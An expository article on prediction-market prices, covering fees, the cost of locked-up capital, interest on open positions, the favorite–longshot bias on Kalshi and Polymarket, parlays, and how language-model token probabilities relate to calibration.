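The Iowa Electronic Markets, a university exchange that supplied much of the early evidence for prediction markets, charged no trading fees, but commercial exchanges do. In March 2023, Kalshi charged both sides 0.07 × p × (1−p) dollars per contract, where p is the price in dollars, and rounded the total for each order up to the next cent. Before rounding, this came to 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract, 0.63 cents on a contract at 10 or 90 cents, and 0.27 cents at 4 or 96 cents. The British exchanges Betfair and Smarkets instead took 2% of winnings.

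*How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* (Whelan, 2023) starts from a market where traders have logarithmic utility and their beliefs are symmetric around the true probability, so the price would be exactly right without fees. If the exchange charges a flat fee of one cent, a trader buys Yes only if their belief is more than a cent above the price, and No only if it is more than a cent below. The people in between, who have the most accurate beliefs, don't trade. The price can still be about right, but only because the errors of the Yes buyers and the No buyers cancel out.

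A one-cent fee adds more risk, relative to the stake, to a cheap contract than to an expensive one. It therefore discourages buyers of longshots slightly more than buyers of favorites, so the two effects don't fully cancel and longshot prices fall. Whelan calculated the size of this effect for four kinds of fee, assuming that beliefs differ more widely when the event is closer to a toss-up.

| Fee | Prices of unlikely outcomes | Average losses after the fee |
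|---|---|---|
| 1 cent per contract, both sides | Up to about 15% below the true probability | About 25% on the cheapest contracts, near zero on the surest |
| 0.07 × p × (1−p), both sides | Up to 3% below | Between 3.5% and 3.8% on longshots, less on favorites |
| 7% of winnings | Slightly below | Slightly higher on longshots than with Kalshi's formula |
| 0.14 × p × (1−p), winners only | Slightly above | Similar to Kalshi's formula |

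The price effects are small in cents. A price 15% below a true probability of 2% is only 0.3 cents too low. The effect on returns is much larger for cheap contracts, because the fee is a bigger share of what the buyer spends. With a one-cent fee, a contract that costs 10 cents and pays out 10% of the time loses its buyers 1 cent on every 11 they spend, or 9%, while one that costs 90 cents and pays out 90% of the time loses them 1.1%.

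Losses on longshots therefore don't prove that longshot prices are too high. In both examples, the price before the fee is a perfect forecast, and correcting it for a favorite–longshot bias would make it worse. Someone checking calibration should compare outcomes with the quoted price, and someone deciding whether to bet should use the price plus the fee.

### The cost of waiting

A trader who buys a contract that settles in a year gives up what the money could have earned elsewhere. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) added this cost to Manski's model. Let β be what a dollar would grow to by the settlement date, such as 1.04 for one year at 4% interest.

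A Yes contract costs p, which would have grown to pβ. Buying it is worthwhile only if the expected payout q is larger, so q must be above pβ. A No contract costs 1−p and has an expected payout of 1−q, so buying it is worthwhile only if 1−q is above (1−p)β. Rearranging this gives the lower limit, and nobody trades if their belief lies in this range:

1 − (1−p)β < q < pβ

The range is always β − 1 wide, which is four percentage points in this example, but its position relative to the price changes. At 50 cents, it runs from 48% to 52%, centered on the price. At 80 cents, it runs from 79.2% to 83.2%, mostly above the price, because the Yes buyer ties up 80 cents and the No buyer only 20.

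A fee of f per contract, paid at purchase, widens the range on both sides. A buyer of Yes needs a belief above (p+f)β, and a buyer of No needs one below 1 − (1−p+f)β. The table uses a one-year wait at 4% and Kalshi's 2023 fee formula.

| Price of Yes | Beliefs at which nobody trades, without a fee | With the fee |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cents | 0.2% to 4.2% | 0% to 4.4% |
| 20 cents | 16.8% to 20.8% | 15.6% to 22.0% |
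| 50 cents | 48.0% to 52.0% | 46.2% to 53.8% |
| 80 cents | 79.2% to 83.2% | 78.0% to 84.4% |
| 96 cents | 95.8% to 99.8% | 95.6% to 100% |

At 4 cents without a fee, only someone who puts the chance below 0.16% gains by betting against the event. At 3.85 cents, that threshold falls to zero, because even someone who knows the event is impossible would pay 96.15 cents for a guaranteed dollar in a year, the same return as a savings account at 4%. The fee raises this minimum price from 3.85 to about 4.1 cents, so at 4 cents even a trader who is certain the event won't happen has no reason to bet against it.

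The floor rises quickly with the length of the wait. Over five years at 4%, β is about 1.22 and the floor is 18 cents even without a fee. An impossible event could trade at 15 cents because nobody is willing to bet against it, and a certain one could trade at 85 cents because nobody would gain by paying more than 82 cents. Recalibration can't fully correct such prices, because two events with chances of 0.1% and 10% might both trade at 15 cents, and any correction formula would give them the same probability.

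Away from the extremes, the cost of waiting can also move the price. At 80 cents, the range of beliefs at which people don't trade lies mostly above the price. If beliefs are concentrated in that range, more potential buyers of Yes than of No stay out, and the price falls. At 20 cents, more buyers of No stay out, and the price rises. Page and Clemen prove this for small values of β − 1 when the distribution of beliefs is symmetric with a single peak, among other cases, and their simulations show the same pattern for traders with logarithmic utility. In Whelan's model, by contrast, a flat fee slightly lowers longshot prices. The results differ because both sides pay the same flat fee, while the cost of waiting falls mainly on buyers of the expensive side.

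The economist Werner Antweiler reached a similar conclusion in 2012 by comparing returns, as Maresca recounts in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026). Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening. If Yes costs 18 cents, traders can buy it for an expected gain of 2 cents on 18, or 11%. If Yes costs 22 cents, they can correct the price by buying No at 78 cents, but their expected gain is 2 cents on 78, or 2.6%. Traders who can earn 4% elsewhere will correct the first price and leave the second. The cheaper side is therefore more likely to stay overpriced, whichever outcome it represents.

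### Long-dated contracts on Intrade

Page and Clemen tested their model on 1,787 markets from Intrade, an exchange that has since closed. The markets opened between 2002 and 2007, almost all ran for more than a month, and they had over 500,000 transactions in total. Page and Clemen grouped markets whose outcomes depended on each other, such as those on rival candidates, and drew ten prices from each group so that a few heavily traded elections wouldn't dominate the sample.

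Contracts at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and contracts at 80 cents paid out 87.4% of the time. For political contracts the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. Page and Clemen's fitted curve for all the markets amounts to a straight line in log odds, with a slope of 1.25 and an intercept near zero. As their model predicts, the bias was stronger for prices recorded more than 100 days before settlement.

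The difficulty of forecasting distant events can't produce the bias by itself, because traders with little information could still be calibrated if they kept their forecasts close to the usual frequency. The number of independent events may matter more, since many of the political contracts depended on the same few elections.

Two of the results don't fit the model well. In the model, nobody buys above 1/β or sells below 1 − 1/β, but people traded long-dated contracts at such prices, and the prices closest to 0 and 100 cents seemed well calibrated. Page and Clemen suggest that these traders enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence the price. Intrade also paid interest on balances above $20,000, which should have weakened the bias among its largest customers.

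Traders may have discounted the future at a much higher rate than bank interest. A simple strategy of buying contracts priced above 50 cents and selling those priced below it earned an average of 9.55% on the later half of the markets, but a trader who discounts the future at 25% a year would gain nothing from it. Frequent traders might discount that heavily, because money locked in one contract can't go into a series of others. Page and Clemen calculate that a trader who makes 2% per trade would earn about 10% from five trades.

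The interest traders lose while their money is locked up is too small to explain the slope of 1.83 that Le estimated for political contracts a week before they resolved. A week's interest is less than 0.1% at an annual rate of 4%, and less than 0.5% even at 25%. A slope of 1.83 implies that a contract priced at 70 cents has a probability of about 83%. Limited budgets could contribute to this gap, since in Manski's model a price of 70 cents is consistent with an average belief of up to 91%. But for the average belief to be 83% at that price, traders' beliefs would have to vary widely and traders would have to bet nearly everything they have.

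### The price of the Second Coming

A 2025 Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return that year shows the cost of waiting almost in isolation. Yes traded as high as 5 cents in its first days and then leveled off at around 3 cents. Traders placed $3.3 million on the question over the year, according to Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026).

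A Yes price of 3 cents didn't mean that traders saw a 3% chance. With nine months to go, someone who bought No at 97 cents and received a dollar would earn 3.1%, or about 4.1% a year. US government debt paid close to that at the time, so Yes would have traded at about the same price if everyone had put the chance at zero. A trader also took on some risk that Polymarket would fail or settle the question wrongly. Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* (2026) reports that buying No in April would have earned 5.5% a year, more than a Treasury bill. That return implies a Yes price of about 4 cents.

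The cost of waiting explains why nobody pushed the price to zero, but not who was buying Yes. Nobody would have much use for the winnings if the event happened. Some people probably bought as a joke, and a few may have been serious. Polymarket also pays traders for posting offers, and for very cheap contracts it pays only those who post offers on both sides, so some bids for Yes may have come from traders seeking those payments.

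Another theory is that the buyers were betting on other traders' need for cash. Suppose someone buys Yes at 3 cents in spring. In autumn, people holding No want their money back to bet on an election. They accept 95 cents for a No contract that cost them 97, which means Yes now trades at 5 cents. The spring buyer sells and makes 2 cents, although the chance of the event hasn't changed. Something similar happened in 2024. Contracts on Kamala Harris winning safely Republican states such as Kentucky rose from about 0.3 cents in late October to about 1.5 cents on election day, as traders sold their No contracts to bet elsewhere.

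If this theory is right, the price depends on how much traders expect to value cash on Polymarket later in the year. That value could differ from what ordinary interest rates would suggest, because moving money onto the exchange takes time and effort. A contract whose outcome everyone knows could therefore measure the cost of waiting, which one might then subtract from other prices.

The measure would need protection from side bets. Polymarket listed the Second Coming question again for 2026, and Yes again traded at around 3 cents. In early February, a second market opened on whether the odds in the first would pass 5% by February 17. Gizmodo reports that the second market traded at about 25%, and that people betting on it bought Yes in the first market to push the odds above 5%. They raised the price to 4.7 cents. Stopping them would have meant paying 95.3 cents for No and waiting until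 the end of the year, for an annual return of between 5% and 6%. That is only modestly better than a savings account, so traders had little reason to oppose them, and a small amount of money bet to influence the second market could raise the odds in the first by half.

### Paying interest on open positions

Exchanges can reduce this problem by paying traders interest on open positions. Kalshi began doing so in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. By early 2026, Kalshi was paying 3.25% and Polymarket 4%. If money could earn 4% elsewhere, Kalshi's rate would lower the price floor on a one-year contract from 3.85 cents to about 0.7 cents, ignoring fees.

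Paying interest does not fully compensate traders who would otherwise buy stocks. Someone who expects 10% from the stock market and disregards its risk would still refuse to bet against an impossible event priced below about 6 cents. The interest also depends on a position's current value, not on what the trader paid. In Maresca's example, someone who spends $500 on 1,000 contracts at 50 cents earns interest on only $250 after the price falls to 25 cents.

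Too few long-dated contracts had settled by early 2026 to show whether interest improves prices, so Maresca tested this with simulated traders. Each market had ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, each with $10,000. Maresca told half of them that they had a high tolerance for risk and the other half that they had a medium one. The event had a true probability of 5% or 95%, which the traders didn't know. Each trader saw the results of 200 random draws with that probability, so one might see 12 successes and infer a probability of around 6%. After ten rounds of trading, they could invest their remaining cash.

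Maresca ran 100 markets in each of four conditions, varying whether the event settled in four days or two years and whether positions earned interest. Leftover cash could earn a guaranteed 8% or an expected 20% in a risky asset over two years, but almost nothing over four days.

| Condition | Average error of the final price | Share of wealth in the market at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Four days, no interest | 2.0 points | 74.9% |
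| Two years, no interest | 2.8 points | 16.9% |
| Four days, interest | 2.0 points | 74.4% |
| Two years, interest | 2.1 points | 61.6% |

Without interest, the longer wait added 0.72 percentage points to the error. Paying interest cut this to 0.12 points and brought most of the money back into the market. Maresca's extension of Antweiler's model to this setting had predicted a bias of about 6 points, so the small effect suggests that earlier work exaggerated the problem.

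The result for prices depends on which price is used. Maresca used the price of the last trade. With the midpoint of the bid and ask instead, the effect of the longer wait on the final price falls to 0.40 points and is no longer statistically significant. A small error also doesn't show that traders were willing to correct mistakes. Suppose a trader believes Yes has a 5% chance and can earn a guaranteed 8% elsewhere. By Page and Clemen's formula, this trader buys Yes only below 4.6 cents and No only when Yes is above 12. A price near 5 cents may last because nobody has a reason to move it. In a real market, a joke or a side bet could push it to 10 cents, and few traders would bet against it.

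The simulation is weaker evidence about how people would behave than about the incentive itself. All the traders were copies of one model, and their instructions stated what their money could earn elsewhere. Maresca cites research in which markets of language models priced assets more rationally than human markets did. The simulated traders also had only one event to bet on, so they never needed cash for another bet, such as one on an election. Maresca had dropped the most cautious type of trader after early trials because it rarely traded. People would probably also commit more money to long contracts that pay interest, since the motive is simple. It is much less certain how far their prices would improve, because the simulation left out gamblers, manipulators and traders who want their cash back early.

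Locked-up capital may also matter less than the theory suggests, since longshot buyers on Polymarket lose at least as much where traders can share collateral between contracts. Direct evidence on the effect of paying interest will take time to collect, because a two-year contract that paid interest from the day it opened could not settle before October 2026 on Kalshi or September 2027 on Polymarket.

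## The favorite–longshot bias and its size today

Longshots (unlikely outcomes) tend to cost too much and favorites (likely ones) too little, a pattern economists call the favorite–longshot bias. Limited budgets and long waits can make cheap contracts overpriced, but bettors were overpaying for longshots long before prediction markets existed, even in horse races that end within minutes. Recent studies find the bias on both Kalshi and Polymarket. Its size depends on the contract's subject, the time left before it settles and, to a surprising degree, how researchers average their results.

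### Returns and calibration

Researchers measure the bias either by returns, the profit or loss on each dollar spent, or by calibration, which compares prices with the share of contracts that pay out. Returns make small errors in low prices look large, because the error is divided by the price. If Yes contracts at 5 cents pay out 3% of the time, the price is two points too high, and buyers lose 40% of their money. The matching No contracts cost 95 cents and pay out 97% of the time, so their price is two points too low, but buyers earn only about 2%.

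At any single price, the two measures agree about the direction of the error. Averages over different prices can disagree. Imagine that half of all longshots cost 1 cent and pay out 0.5% of the time, while the other half cost 8 cents and pay out 9.5% of the time:

| Price | Pays out | Error in points | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 0.5% | −0.5 | −50% |
| 8 cents | 9.5% | +1.5 | +19% |
| Average | | +0.5 | −16% |

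Someone who spends the same amount on every contract loses 16%, although the contracts pay out more often on average than their prices imply. The return is what should matter to a bettor, but a reader who wants to turn a price into a probability needs the error in percentage points at that price.

### Risk, misjudgment and private information

The pattern was first found at the racetrack, where the psychologist Richard Griffith reported in 1949 that American bettors overrated horses with little chance of winning and underrated the favorites. *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) recounts that Mukhtar Ali found the same pattern in 1977 in more than 20,000 races. Racetracks keep part of every bet, so bettors usually lose money even on favorites, but they lose more on longshots.

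Bettors might know the odds and accept poor returns because they enjoy a small chance of a big win, or they might overestimate small chances. Ordinary bets on the winner don't show which explanation is right, because someone who pays 5 cents for a 3% chance of winning $1 may believe the chance is 5%, or may know it is 3% and like the gamble.

*Explaining the Favorite–Long Shot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) tests whether bettors enjoy risk or misjudge the odds, using compound bets such as the exacta, which requires naming the first two horses in order. In an invented example, bettors pay 12 cents for a 10% chance of winning $1 and 2 cents for a 1% chance. An exacta that depends on two steps, each with a 10% chance, has a 1% chance overall. Bettors who know the odds and enjoy risk should pay 2 cents for it, as for any other 1% chance. Bettors who misjudge each step would treat each 10%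 chance as 12% and pay 1.44 cents. Snowberg and Wolfers checked which explanation of ordinary bets also fitted compound bets, and the evidence favored misjudgment. The test depends on bettors misjudging each step rather than the overall chance, because bettors who mistook the overall 1% for 2% would also pay 2 cents.

A third explanation doesn't assume that bettors make mistakes or love risk. Racetracks generally use a parimutuel system, in which the winners share a pool of all bets, so nobody knows the final odds when betting. In *Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds?*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2008) argue that heavy betting on a horse reveals favorable private information, but too late for anyone to act on it.

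Suppose two horses look equally good to the public, and 100 bettors each have a private opinion that is right 60% of the time. Each bets a dollar, and 60 of them back horse A, so the pool implies a 60% chance for A. But each opinion for A multiplies its odds by 1.5, and each opinion against divides them by 1.5. The surplus of 20 opinions makes A almost certain to win, so the pool greatly underprices the favorite.

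The bias can also reverse. With only three bettors, two of whom back A, the pool implies 67% although A's chance is 60%. Random betting has a similar effect. If only two in every 100 bettors have private opinions and the rest choose blindly, a 60–40 split in favor of A implies 60% although A's chance is just 54%. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Noise, Information, and the Favorite-Longshot Bias in Parimutuel Predictions* (2010), the direction and size of the bias depend on the ratio of private information to noise.

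Le points out that this mechanism doesn't carry over to Kalshi and Polymarket, where people trade continuously. A trader there who sees heavy buying can respond before the event is settled. Private information could still matter in other ways, for example if well-informed traders sell longshots to people who know less.

### Kalshi: small errors and large losses

The most detailed study of returns on Kalshi is *Makers and Takers* by Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026). They collected prices for 46,282 contracts that traded between 2021 and April 2025. They left out contracts open for less than a day or with less than $1,000 in trading. For each of the rest, they took the last price before the market closed and the prices at 24-hour intervals before that, up to ten days back. This gave 313,972 prices, counting the Yes and No sides separately. About two-thirds of them were 10 cents or less or 90 cents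 or more.

On average, people who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit. The average return across all contracts was −20% before fees, even though traders only exchange money with each other, because the average counts a 5-cent purchase and a 95-cent purchase equally. In the 5-cent example, one side loses 40% and the other earns 2%, which averages to −19%, although the loss and the gain are both 2 cents.

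The errors in the prices were much smaller than these losses suggest. Bürgi and colleagues fitted a straight line to the gap between outcomes and prices. Their fit implies that contracts at 5 cents pay out about 3.4% of the time, those at 70 cents about 71%, and those at 95 cents about 96.5%. This corresponds to a recalibration slope of about 1.13 near the ends of the scale. The average error from reading Kalshi's prices as probabilities would usually be less than two percentage points, though much larger for some subjects.

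The bias appeared at every time measured, from ten days before closing to the final trade, and in all five groups of contracts sorted by trading volume. It was less than half as strong in early 2025 as in 2024, but the estimate for 2025 is imprecise.

Kalshi's records also show who posted each offer (the maker) and who accepted it (the taker). After fees, makers lost 9.6% on average and takers lost 31.5%. Takers do worse partly because they pay more for the same contract to trade immediately. The higher price can't explain the whole bias, because makers also lost money on the cheapest contracts.

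Bürgi and colleagues built a model in which traders disagree, try to maximize their profit, and choose whether to post offers or accept them. To match the actual returns, they had to assume that the average belief lies between 6% and 12% of the way from the true probability to 50%. In the middle of that range, traders on average believe that a 5% chance is about 9%. Without this tendency, the model predicts that makers earn their highest returns on the cheapest contracts, the reverse of what happened. This mismatch is good evidence that disagreement and fees alone don't produce the pattern. It is weaker evidence that traders misjudge probabilities, because the model assumes that no trader enjoys gambling. If some real traders do, the estimate of misjudgment would include the effect of that enjoyment.

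Professional investors could in principle remove the bias by selling longshots, but the rewards are modest. Makers who bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 33%. Even in the busiest tenth of contracts, total trading averaged about $526,000, so a large investor would soon move the price. Bürgi and colleagues add that traders may not have known about the bias, in which case publicizing the bias could weaken it.

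### Polymarket: three averages of the same trades

In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) analyzed 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts on Polymarket between November 2022 and March 2026. They defined longshots as purchases below 10 cents and favorites as purchases at 90 cents or more. They calculated what each purchase would have earned, before fees, if the buyer had kept it until the event was settled. The average return on longshots depends on the averaging method.

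| Averaging method | Longshot return | 95% interval | Longshot error in points | Favorite return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All money pooled | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% | −0.23 | +0.83% |
| Every contract counts equally | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% | +0.24 | +0.28% |
| Every event counts equally | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% | +0.20 | +0.39% |

An event here is a heading under which Polymarket lists related contracts, such as one for each candidate in an election. When every contract counts equally, longshots lose money even though they pay out slightly more often than their prices imply. The same conflict appears in the table of 1-cent and 8-cent contracts.

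Averaging returns by contract and averaging them by event can give different results, because an event with many contracts can produce many losing longshots at once. In an extreme example, 29 longshot candidates in one election all lose, and in a separate event a single longshot at 5 cents wins, a return of 1,900%. The average return is −33% over the 30 contracts but +900% over the two events. On Polymarket, events with more than 25 contracts made up less than 1% of events but 15% of the contracts with longshot purchases, and those contracts lost 34% on average. The pooled figure is lower still because bettors spent most on longshots in events where longshots did badly.

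Each of the three averages has limitations. The pooled average measures the return on all the money spent, and its loss looks real, though the interval includes zero. The uncertainty comes largely from the cheapest contracts, where a few winners can change the total. Without purchases at 2 cents or less, the pooled loss is 23.8%, with an interval from 12.8% to 34.7%. Counting contracts equally describes a typical listing, but it overstates how much independent evidence there is, because all the candidates in an election share one result. Counting events equally avoids this problem, but Polymarket groups questions inconsistently, and the average gain becomes a 4.9% loss when longshots are defined more broadly, as contracts below 20 cents.

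The bias is easier to see at middling prices. With contracts counted equally, purchases at 35 to 40 cents paid out 5.9 percentage points less often than their price implied, and those at 60 to 65 cents paid out 7.3 points more often. Both errors imply a slope of roughly 1.5 or 1.6. At that slope, a 7.5-cent contract would be worth only about 2 cents, an error of 5 points, but no price range below 10 cents had an average error of more than about half a point. Applying the slope from middling prices to longshots would therefore overcorrect them badly.

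Returns on longshots also differ by subject. Longshots in politics lost 16% with contracts counted equally and 46% with money pooled. Those in cryptocurrency lost 15% and 13% by the same two methods. In sports, neither average differed reliably from zero. Weather longshots lost 25% by one method and gained 25% by the other.

### Testing the explanations on Polymarket

Fees don't account for the losses. In contracts without reported fees, longshots still lost 5.2% when contracts are counted equally and 20.8% when money is pooled, although the interval for the pooled figure again includes zero.

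The cost of locked-up capital doesn't seem to account for them either. To sell a Yes contract, a trader first spends a dollar to create a Yes and a No. Doing this for all three candidates in an election takes three dollars. For some events, Polymarket lets traders share the collateral, so one dollar creates a Yes for each candidate, because only one can pay out. This should make overpriced longshots easier to sell. Yet longshots lost 25.8% of the money spent on them in events with shared collateral and 9.8% elsewhere. These figures give no sign that sharing collateral reduces the bias, though they don't show that it makes the bias worse, since the events themselves differ.

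Makers and takers get different returns on Polymarket, as they do on Kalshi. With contracts counted equally, buyers who accepted an offer (takers) lost 31% on longshots, while buyers who posted their own (makers) lost 3.5%. Inexperience explains little of these losses, because when Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe sorted accounts into five groups by past activity, longshot buyers in every group lost at least 21%.

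If people generally misjudged small chances, the effect should appear in sports, which has the most contracts, and be obvious at the lowest prices. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe find neither pattern. Misjudgment explains prices in the middle of the range better than those at either end.

They also looked for gamblers who keep buying longshots. The tenth of accounts with the strongest past taste for longshots made 26.6% of the next month's longshot purchases and lost 22.0% on them, compared with 20.3% for everyone else. The researchers see this as evidence against the idea that a distinct group of risk-lovers sustains the bias. The stronger evidence is that other accounts made almost three-quarters of the purchases. The similar loss rates are weaker evidence, because two people who pay 3 cents for the same contract get the same return whatever their motives, so there was little reason to expect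 gamblers to lose more per dollar.

Longshot losses were 28.7% for contracts with the most previous trading, compared with 4% to 7% in the other three groups. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe note that Ottaviani and Sørensen's model predicts a stronger bias where more informed people bet. Le's objection about continuous trading applies here, so the match with the model may be a coincidence. Heavily traded contracts also tend to concern different subjects from lightly traded ones, although the researchers ranked contracts within each subject to limit this problem.

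### Slopes by subject and time

Le estimated recalibration slopes from 353 million trades on the two exchanges up to the end of 2025, leaving out prices below 5 cents or above 95 cents. The table gives the slopes for Kalshi. Slopes above 1 indicate the favorite–longshot bias, and slopes below 1 indicate the reverse.

| Subject | Last hour | 1–2 days left | 2–7 days left | 1–4 weeks left | Over a month left |
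|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

The bias tends to grow with the time a market has left, and it is unusually large in politics at almost every time horizon. A check that doesn't assume a linear relationship in log odds gives similar results. At a price of 75 cents, the estimated payout rate was 89% in politics, 78% in sports and 69% in weather.

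The individual slopes are less precise than the table suggests. When Le allowed for trades that depend on the same result, the standard errors were about 50 times as large as they would be if every trade were independent. Le also split the data by trade size, into 216 combinations, and found that about half of the variation among their slopes was estimation noise. The difference between 0.82 and 0.96 in finance may therefore be noise. The high slopes for politics are more trustworthy, since Polymarket's political contracts also had a high average slope, 1.45.

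Slopes vary even within politics. They ranged from 1.53 to 2.87 for Electoral College contracts, depending on the time left, and from 0.54 to 1.64 for contracts about the Trump administration. Between one and three hours before closing, the slope for politics as a whole dropped to 0.93, mainly because contracts about the Trump administration made up 63% of trades in that period and the rest erred in opposite directions.

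Bürgi and colleagues used many of the same Kalshi contracts but found a weaker bias in politics than in most other subjects, and they couldn't reliably distinguish it from zero. Weighting probably explains much of the disagreement. Bürgi and colleagues counted one price per contract per day, while Le's table gives larger trades more weight. On Kalshi, political trades of more than 100 contracts had a slope of 1.74, compared with 1.19 for trades of a single contract. Le found no reliable difference of this kind on Polymarket. The high political slopes therefore reflect the prices at which most of the money changed hands, and may exaggerate the bias in a thinly traded political contract.

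### Weather and sports near the end

Qiu and Qiu examined why weather behaves differently, using Polymarket contracts on the daily maximum temperature in ten cities from December 2025 to July 2026. Each day's contracts usually divide the possible temperatures into seven to eleven ranges, and exactly one pays out. Two days before the warmest part of the day, ranges priced below 10 cents were too expensive by about one point. Six hours before the warmest part, ranges priced between 75 and 95 cents were too expensive by about ten points.

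Traders therefore seem to overestimate the chances of unlikely temperatures two days ahead and of the favorite on the day itself. Qiu and Qiu tested whether betting against the favorites in July, in the last twelve hours, would be profitable. The bets earned 51% after fees, with a 95% interval of 2% to 103%, but there were only 184 of them and the calculation ignores the bid–ask spread. The overall temperature forecasts still improved as the peak approached, because these overpriced favorites were a small part of the market.

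Sports contracts seem to err in the opposite direction just before the market closes. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) analyzed 23 million Kalshi trades, made from March to May 2026, on which team would win a basketball, baseball or hockey game. Prices matched outcomes almost perfectly between four hours and half an hour before the market closed, but not in the last ten minutes, when hockey contracts at 10 to 40 cents almost never paid out and those well above 50 cents nearly always did. The slopes in those ten minutes were 1.6 for basketball, 2.1 for baseball and 4.6 for hockey.

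Leading teams won more often than their prices implied. Moshrefi suggests that traders with losing positions buy the other side at a high price as insurance, but such buying would make leading teams too expensive, so they would win less often than their prices implied. Moshrefi acknowledges that the data can't rule out other explanations.

Much of this pattern may come from how the last ten minutes are defined. These markets close when the game ends. If a hockey team that is one goal behind scores late, the game goes to overtime, and many trades from before the goal no longer fall in the last ten minutes. The remaining trades come disproportionately from games in which the trailing team didn't recover. A team priced at 30 cents could therefore have a real 30% chance of winning and still almost never win in this sample. The effect should be strongest in hockey, where a late comeback usually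 leads to overtime, and hockey does have the most extreme slope. Someone watching a live game can't apply a correction based on the last ten minutes, because they don't know exactly when the game will end.

### Parlays

A parlay is a contract that pays only if several events, called legs, all happen. If the legs are independent and their prices are true probabilities, the parlay's fair price is the product of those prices. For example, a parlay of two 50-cent legs is worth 25 cents.

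Moshrefi compared the prices of 12,639 Kalshi parlays with the prices of their legs at about the same moment. The legs came from different games, so they should have been close to independent, and each had between half an hour and four hours left, when single-game prices were well calibrated. With two to four legs, the typical parlay cost almost exactly the product of its legs' prices. The markup over that product grew to about 7% with eight legs, 22% with ten and 31% with eleven, though each of the longest groups had fewer than 70 parlays. A parlay of eleven legs at 80 cents each should cost 8.6 cents, but with the typical markup it would cost about 11.3 cents.

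A parlay is a compound bet like the exacta, so this result is evidence about which explanation is right. If buyers judged each leg separately, a parlay would cost the product of its legs' prices. Long parlays cost more than that, which suggests that buyers treat each one as a single longshot and overpay for the chance of a large win. Sellers may also charge more because long parlays are harder to price, and we can't separate these possibilities with Moshrefi's data.

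Parlays also won less often than their prices implied. Those priced at 30 cents won about 24% of the time, and those at 40 cents about 30%. In log odds, both gaps are mainly a shift, so correcting them requires an intercept of about −0.3 or −0.4. A correction for the favorite–longshot bias would not remove this shift, because it stretches prices away from 50 cents and leaves a parlay at 50 cents unchanged. But the shortfall may partly reflect bad luck, since it is much larger than the markup on short parlays. All the parlays come from 15 days of games, and popular teams probably appeared in many of them.

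### Reading a price with and without its context

A reader who knows only that a contract costs 70 cents can't improve much on an estimate of 70%. On average, Kalshi prices at that level need a correction of less than one point, and the reader can't tell whether this contract is typical. Le's estimates at 75 cents range from 69% to 89% across subjects, which gives a better idea of the uncertainty than the average does. Prices are still useful for ranking, since higher-priced contracts pay out more often.

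A price of 5 cents is good evidence that an event is unlikely, but it doesn't reliably distinguish a 3% chance from a 6% chance, because both are within the errors that these studies found. That difference matters a great deal for comparing risks or deciding whether to buy, though it hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether to expect the event. At that price, buyers lose 40% on average if the true chance is 3% and gain 20% if it is 6%.

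Knowing a market's subject and the time left before it settles narrows the range of plausible corrections. A political favorite a week or more before settlement is probably more likely to win than its price implies. Prices during a game need no correction. In temperature markets, the leading outcome on the day itself is probably less likely than its price implies. These adjustments are rough, since one unusual election year can change the figures for politics.

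The strength of the evidence for such a correction depends partly on how many separate events the contracts come from. A thousand losing longshots would be strong evidence that cheap contracts are overpriced if each came from a separate event, but much weaker evidence if they all came from twenty elections.

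## What a token probability measures

Traders' money, beliefs and tastes can make market prices unreliable as probabilities. A language model calculates each token probability, which is the probability that a certain piece of text comes next. Token probabilities sometimes also match how often the model's answers are right, depending on how developers trained the model, what text comes before the answer, and whether one counts every wording of the same answer.

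### From scores to probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually contains tens of thousands of tokens or more. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

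probability of token i = exp(score_i) / (exp(score_1) + exp(score_2) + …)

Suppose only three tokens could follow a question: "Yes" with a score of 2, "No" with a score of 1 and "Perhaps" with a score of 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising the score of "Yes" by 1 adds 1 to its log odds, which multiplies its odds by 2.72.

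The program that runs the model then picks a token, often at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 90%, the probability of a five-token answer is 59% and that of a twenty-token answer is 12%. Longer answers therefore tend to have lower probabilities, even if nothing in them is doubtful.

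A common remedy is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is their product raised to the power 1/T for an answer of T tokens. In this example it is 90% at any length. The geometric mean is easier to compare across answers, but it is not the probability of any event.

### Text and truth

A base model, which is trained only to predict text, might assign 70% to "yes" as the next token after a question. If its token probabilities are calibrated, "yes" would come next about 70% of the time in text like its training data. This is different from a 70% chance that "yes" is correct. Suppose the question "Does the color red make bulls angry?" appears on 100 web pages, followed on 70 of them by "yes", which is the popular belief, and on 30 by "no". A model that matches these frequencies gives "yes" a probability of 70%, although the right answer is no.

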